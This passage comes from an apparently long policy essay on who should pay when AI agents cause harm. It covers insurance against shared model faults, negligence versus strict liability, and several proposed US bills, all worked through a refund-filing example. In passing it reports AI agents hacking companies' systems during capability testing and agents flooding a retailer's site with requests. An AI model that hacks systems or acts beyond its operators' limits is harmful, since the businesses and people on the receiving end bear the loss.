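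Specialist products are filling part of the gap. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for AI risks such as false output or a model that performs worse than promised. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk with its own money. Monitoring could help insurers price agents' risks, which the actuary James Li says in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* is hard because agents behave unpredictably and leave thin records of what they did.

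### Why shared faults are hard to insure

The larger problem is that many customers may claim at once, and better records would not solve it. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass a whole defective batch and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 claims firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a $500,000 loss. The expected cost is:

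1,000 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $5 million a year

If the losses are independent, about ten firms will claim in a typical year, and more than 20 will do so only about twice in 1,000 years. The insurer can therefore cover the claims in almost every year with about $10 million. If all the firms use the same model and a single fault would hit them together, the expected cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other.

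To keep its promise, the insurer would need access to $500 million at all times. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer would have to pay them $40 million a year. That is $40,000 per customer, on top of each customer's expected loss of $5,000. If the losses were independent, investors' returns would add only $800 per customer. An insurer could reduce the problem by covering firms that use different models, but only a few companies make the most widely used ones.

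A shared fault also affects how a policy counts losses. Many liability policies have a deductible and a limit for each "occurrence", and most American courts count occurrences by looking for a common cause. If the claims firm's policy has a $1,000 deductible, 800 unrelated mistakes of $50 each would each fall below it, and the insurer would pay nothing. If one misread date format caused them all, they would probably be a single occurrence, and the insurer would owe $39,000. But the limit would then apply only once, so a much larger run of errors could exhaust it.

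Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for losses that one model or platform causes at many organisations at once. With such an exclusion, the claims firm's policy would still cover ordinary errors, which the firm could probably afford to pay for itself, but not a fault in a widely used model, which is the loss most likely to bankrupt the firm and leave the retailer with $40,000.

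## Choosing between the proposed laws

Legislators could replace many of these rules, and members of Congress have drafted several bills on harm caused by AI agents. The bills differ mainly in whether a company must pay for harm even if it was not at fault. That choice can affect how many acts an agent performs as well as how carefully it performs them.

### Care and quantity

The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Drivers can cause fewer accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less, which economists call reducing their activity level. Negligence encourages only more careful driving, because a driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing however far he drives. Strict liability also encourages driving less, because every extra mile adds to the accidents he can expect to pay for.

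The claims firm also chooses how many requests to make. In this simplified example, it can buy only one check, which cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%. With the check, each request still costs the retailer 50 cents on average (1% of $50) and earns the firm 30 cents after expenses.

Under negligence, the firm owes nothing because it has taken reasonable care. It files all 40,000 requests and earns $12,000, while the retailer loses $20,000. Under strict liability, the firm would take the same care but lose 20 cents on each request, so it would file none.

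In practice some requests are worth more than others. If 5,000 of them earn $1.70 each and the other 35,000 earn 10 cents, the average is still 30 cents, but strict liability now stops only the less valuable ones:

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Requests filed | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Firm's earnings before damages | $12,000 | $8,500 |
| Retailer's loss before damages | $20,000 | $2,500 |
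| Damages the firm pays | None | $2,500 |
| Combined result for both | $8,000 loss | $6,000 gain |

A court could reach the same result under negligence law by finding that a reasonable firm would have filed only 5,000 requests. But the court would need to know what each request was worth to the firm. Under strict liability, the firm works that out from its own accounts.

The table overstates the loss to society, because a false refund moves money to the firm's customer instead of destroying it. The outage is a better example of such a loss, since some shoppers who could not reach the website bought nothing.

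The argument also depends on victims collecting damages. If they recover only a fifth of their losses, a request costs the firm 10 cents in damages instead of 50, and the 35,000 less valuable requests break even. Few retailers would sue over $50, so without class actions or public enforcement, strict liability would do little to reduce the volume. Strict liability could also make retailers less careful, because those that expect full compensation have less reason to limit the rate of requests. Courts can counter this by awarding less to careless victims.

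### Charging the company that chooses the volume

Strict liability limits volume most directly when it falls on the operator, who decides how many requests to file. The American proposals for strict liability mostly target developers, who would have to pass the cost on through their prices. If the developer charged 50 cents more per request, the claims firm would drop the same 35,000 requests as before.

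A developer with thousands of customers may not know which of them do the most harm. If the average customer's agent does two cents of harm per request, the developer might charge everyone two cents more. The claims firm would still make eight cents on its least valuable requests, and careful customers would subsidise it. If the developer instead added the cost to a flat monthly fee, the number of requests would not change unless the higher fee drove the customer away. Developers could charge customers according to their record, as car insurers do, but they would need reliable reports of harm from people who have no contract with them.

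### The White House position

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing law would be more effective than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Bessent told Congress that safety depends on creators being "liable for what they build and generate", as quoted in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

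Bessent's words describe strict liability better than they describe existing law. Under existing law, a developer that took reasonable care and sold no defective product generally owes nothing, and a victim who lost only money may recover nothing even from a careless developer. The administration's own framework for legislation also favours narrower liability. According to The Fulcrum's summary, the framework recommends that Congress avoid open-ended liability and that developers not be held responsible when a third party misuses their tools.

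On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a security incident, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told companies to report such incidents immediately and remedy all the harm. Eastland reports that the task force did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. Such a statement does not give victims a right to damages.

The strongest reason to rely on existing law is that courts can adapt it. Paul Ohm, who favours new legislation, told senators the common law was flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call. But courts adapt the law slowly, and only when someone brings a case. Under existing law, the retailer in the refund example has a reasonable claim for the $60,000 outage, an uncertain one for the false refunds, and probably none for errors that remain after the firm has taken reasonable care.

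### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents.

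A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the bill's main provisions. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

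These provisions would largely close the gap that the attack on Hugging Face exposed. Prosecutors could ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable for a test of how well its agents could hack. They would not have to find an employee who meant to break into a particular company's computers. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the criminal provisions could apply only to attacks that happened after they took effect.

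The standard for developers is low for a criminal offence. "Should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms, and American criminal law usually requires something worse than ordinary carelessness. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Hawley earlier spoke of "reckless design", which would be a more conventional basis for criminal punishment because recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk.

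The bill would do little for the retailer. A false statement on a public refund form is not hacking, so the bill probably doesn't cover the $40,000. It is more likely to cover the outage, because the hacking law's definition of damage includes making a system unavailable. The retailer might succeed if the firm knew that 67 requests a second would probably crash a small website and sent them anyway. The number of requests would then be evidence of the firm's state of mind, but sending many requests would not itself break the law.

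### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley also sponsors the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat. Durbin introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). The bill would class AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle the argument over whether software is a product.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let claimants sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise, and a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The last ground is strict liability. "Developer" includes anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies the system, so it covers both the system provider and the model developer.

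Several provisions would help a victim of an AI agent. The definition of design includes training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that a misread date was nobody's design choice. A court could infer a defect when an accident is the kind that defects ordinarily cause. The definition of harm also includes financial injury, which the EU's new directive leaves out. A developer could not use contracts to limit its liability unreasonably.

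Operators would face much less liability. An operator would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it (a use the developer intended would not count as misuse). If an operator did neither, the judge would have to dismiss it from the case, provided the developer was in court and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the operator might have to pay what the developer would have owed.

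In the refund example, the missing speed limit is a good basis for a claim against the system provider, which could easily have supplied a safer default. A claim over the false requests is harder to make, because claims of careless design usually require showing that a reasonable alternative design existed. An agent that still makes mistakes in 1% of requests after every sensible check may not be defective. The retailer would then bear the remaining $20,000 a day, as it does under negligence.

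Under the bill, the claims firm would probably escape the federal lawsuit, even though it chose how many requests to send. If the provider marketed the agent for filing refund requests in bulk, sending 40,000 of them is an intended use. The company that built the agent would then remain as the defendant. The retailer could still try a state negligence claim against the firm, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

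The retailer might also have no right to sue under the bill if it is incorporated, although a shopkeeper who trades under her own name would. The sections on liability refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the list of those who can sue covers attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, and elsewhere the bill distinguishes individuals from corporations. If the sponsors want to protect small businesses, as the bill's findings suggest, they need to amend the list.

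### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as a discussion draft, a stage before formal introduction. Stanciuc reports that the act would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that third parties could sue developers more easily under the act.

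This approach would do the most for the retailer if the final definition of harm includes purely financial loss. The developer would owe $20,000 a day for the false requests that remain after reasonable checks, and the retailer would not have to prove what went wrong. Compensation for the outage is less certain because most of the requests that caused it were honest. The developer could argue that any misconduct was the firm's decision to send them all at once.

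Under this bill, a developer would owe more with each harmful act, so the number of acts would matter more than under the other two bills. But that number would affect the claims firm only through the developer's prices.

| | Who pays | Standard | Harms covered | Whether volume matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, which the White House prefers | Parties at fault, employers, and makers and sellers of defective products | Mostly negligence | Injury and property damage, and sometimes purely financial loss | More acts require more care |
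| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Knowledge and recklessness for operators, unreasonable safeguards for developers | Hacking | As evidence of what a company knew |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and operators who modify or misuse the system | Negligence, with strict liability for dangerous defects | Injury, property damage, distress, and financial or reputational harm | More harm from a defect, but no limit on ordinary use |
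| CLAIM Act | Developers | Strict liability | Harm caused by their agents | Each harmful act adds to the developer's bill |

None of the three proposals has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act concerns agents' access to large platforms and does not divide losses among the parties.

### Arguments for strict liability

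Gabriel Weil has made the most sustained case for strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he starts from an old rule about "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The activity must be uncommon and able to create large risks for others even when done carefully. Anyone hurt by flying rubble can recover damages from the blaster without proving carelessness, and Weil thinks the development of the most advanced AI deserves similar treatment.

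The comparison works better for OpenAI's hacking tests than for the claims firm. Few companies run hundreds of agents without safeguards to test how well they can break into computers, and the risk to strangers is large. Thousands of businesses use agents for paperwork, and a false refund request injures nobody. A court following the old rule would probably not apply it to the firm, so strict liability for everyday agents would need legislation or a different justification.

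One such justification is that the people who profit from a risk should pay for it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for people outside the company. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, favours liability because it would move the risk from the public to companies that hope to make fortunes. This justification fits the retailer's case, because the retailer gains nothing from the firm's agent.

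Another justification for strict liability is that victims don't need the developer's internal records to show what a careful company would have done. They still have to prove causation, so strict liability doesn't help a retailer that can't connect the requests to a particular agent.

Supporters of strict liability disagree about how far it should extend. Ohm recommended it for serious physical injury or death. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has written a model state law, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would impose strict liability only on developers of the most advanced models, and only for catastrophic harm. The act's stated reason is that such harm could be too large for any victim or operator to absorb or insure.

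Both limits would exclude the refund example and probably most harm from large numbers of small acts. If agents took $50 from each of a million people, the total would be $50 million, but no victim would have suffered anything close to a catastrophe. A legislature that wanted to cover such cases would have to say whether a court adds the losses together before deciding how serious they are.

### Objections and replies

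The administration's concern about open-ended liability has some merit. If 1,000 claims firms used one model and each cost retailers $20,000 a day, the developer would owe $20 million a day, and it might be unable to insure against a fault that all the firms shared. Supporters can answer that the retailers would lose that money whether or not anyone compensated them. Legislators could keep liability but limit the number of claimants, for instance by covering only parties that the agent directed its acts at.

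Critics also object that developers would pay for their customers' carelessness. This is a good argument about the outage, since the claims firm chose to send 40,000 requests in ten minutes, but it is weaker when the customer couldn't have known about the fault. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball concedes that advocates of AI liability have a point and asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risk. The best answer is probably to make both the developer and the operator liable to the victim, and let the developer recover its payment from an operator who chose a reckless volume. The developer would then bear the risk that the operator can't pay.

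The broadest objection is that liability discourages innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) warns that Hawley's bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. At the hearing where Ohm spoke, Republican senators including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. In its summary of the AI LEAD Act, the Senate Judiciary Committee replies that the bill only gives companies a reason to build safer systems and does not stop them from innovating.

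Strict liability can, however, stop activities that do more good than harm. Suppose each 30-cent request also saves the customer 40 cents' worth of trouble that the firm cannot charge for. The total benefit is then 70 cents and the harm is 50 cents, so the requests are worth filing. But the firm would stop filing them, because it would owe 50 cents for each and gain only 30. This objection is strongest for agents whose benefits spread well beyond paying customers, such as those used in medical research, and weaker for a claims firm that could raise its fee.

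*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would burden small developers and that norms for AI are too new for existing tort law. The second point arguably supports strict liability over negligence. If nobody knows what reasonable care requires, a jury in a negligence case has to guess, whereas under strict liability it only has to decide whether the agent caused the harm. Frazier's concern about small developers is harder to answer, because a start-up cannot absorb losses that a large company easily could. But people harmed by a start-up's agent lose just as much, and may be less likely to be compensated.

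Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers and reward releases that are hard to trace. These objections apply particularly to the CLAIM Act. A strict rule would therefore need to come with a duty to keep logs and a presumption against any company that loses them.

Weil also disagrees with Ramakrishnan and two co-authors about the role of tort law. They see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators can set proper safety rules, while Weil wants it to be the main tool. For the refund example, combining regulation with tort law makes more sense. A regulator could limit the rate of requests before any website crashed, but it could not decide in advance how much each false request would cost.

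### The stick, the carrot and the net

In a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel sorts policies into a "stick", a "carrot" and a "net". The stick is tort liability, which Haykel worries developers will avoid by blaming the user. The reporter whose agent bought the eggs had logged it in to his grocery account, which could defeat his claim where contributory negligence still applies. The retailer would have a stronger claim because it never used the agent.

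To strengthen the deterrent, Haykel suggests that courts presume a developer liable if its agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had complied or had used reasonable safeguards. Victims would then have to produce much less technical evidence, but Haykel acknowledges that clear standards for AI agents do not yet exist. A limit on how fast an agent can send requests would be one of the easier standards to write.

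Some of the proposed laws would protect developers from liability if they accept outside scrutiny. Under California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, private organisations would audit and certify developers, who would then have a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish detailed documentation. Haykel points out that auditors who compete for customers may compete by being lenient, that an audit can go out of date within weeks, and that the riskiest developers may not volunteer.

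Haykel therefore considers more limited forms of protection. A certified developer might be immune to claims from its own customers, who chose to use the agent, but remain liable to strangers. This would suit the retailer well. Capping damages would be worse at machine scale. With a cap of $500,000 a year and 50 cents of harm per request, the claims firm would reach the cap after a million requests, or 25 days, and could keep filing for the rest of the year without owing more.

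One proposal is a fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault. The US programme for vaccine injuries has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A fund could pay 800 retailers $50 each without 800 lawsuits, but it would need reliable data on how often agents cause harm. Haykel also warns that companies might take less care if the fund paid for their mistakes, and that the safest companies would leave the fund if membership were voluntary. One suggestion is to begin with a trial covering financial agents' unauthorised transactions above a minimum sum. A high minimum would exclude the small, repeated losses that agents can easily cause.

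The fund's effect on volume depends on how companies pay into it. A flat annual fee would cost the claims firm the same whether it filed 40 requests or 40,000. A charge of 50 cents per request would raise $20,000 a day, enough to cover the expected loss, and would stop the firm from filing requests worth only 10 cents. This works like a pollution tax, which Weil discusses as an alternative to liability in an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. But somebody has to estimate the harm in advance, and a single charge for all agents would penalise accurate ones.

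Haykel wants policymakers to combine the three approaches. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund offers a model, because it can compensate victims promptly and then recover the money from the responsible party. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the retailer while the claims firm, the provider and the developer argued about their shares. It would also protect the retailer if the claims firm were bankrupt.

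### What an operator's duty would have to specify

None of the three bills specifies how much an operator's agent may do. A separate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, comes closer. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would impose a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. But this duty is so general that an operator might not learn what volume of activity was acceptable until a jury decided that its agent had exceeded it.

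A workable duty would first have to define what counts towards the volume. If the law allowed 1,000 requests a day per agent, the claims firm could run 40 agents and still send 40,000. The count should therefore include every copy working for the same operator or its affiliated companies. It should also measure the rate at which each recipient receives requests, because a high rate can cause outages. The total across all recipients matters for errors, since 40,000 requests to 40,000 different retailers would crash no website but could still include 800 false ones.

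The law would then need a threshold. A fixed number would soon look arbitrary, as the definition of an autodialler did. A better test might be whether the agent acts faster than the operator's staff could check its work. One employee who spends two minutes on each request can review 240 in an eight-hour day. If the agent handles more requests than the staff could review, the law could require the precautions described earlier, including a cap that the agent cannot change, staged release and a tested way to stop every copy. The consumer who asks an assistant to book a class would never reach the threshold.

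The cap should depend partly on what the operator can pay. If a shared fault could make every request false, the most the firm could owe for false refunds is the number of requests between checks multiplied by $50. A firm with $500,000 could therefore release 10,000 requests at a time:

$500,000 ÷ $50 = 10,000

The firm would need $2 million in assets or insurance to release all 40,000 at once. This rule would also restrain firms with almost no assets. It would be harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because nobody can say how much its worst single act would cost.

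Finally, the law would have to decide who pays for the harm that remains when an operator has complied. If compliance were a complete defence, the firm would go back to filing the 35,000 requests that each earn it 10 cents and cost the retailer 50. To prevent that, the law would have to make operators above the threshold strictly liable for the remaining loss, or make them pay into a fund for each act. It would also have to let anyone the agent contacted recover purely financial losses, or most of the retailer's claim could still fail.
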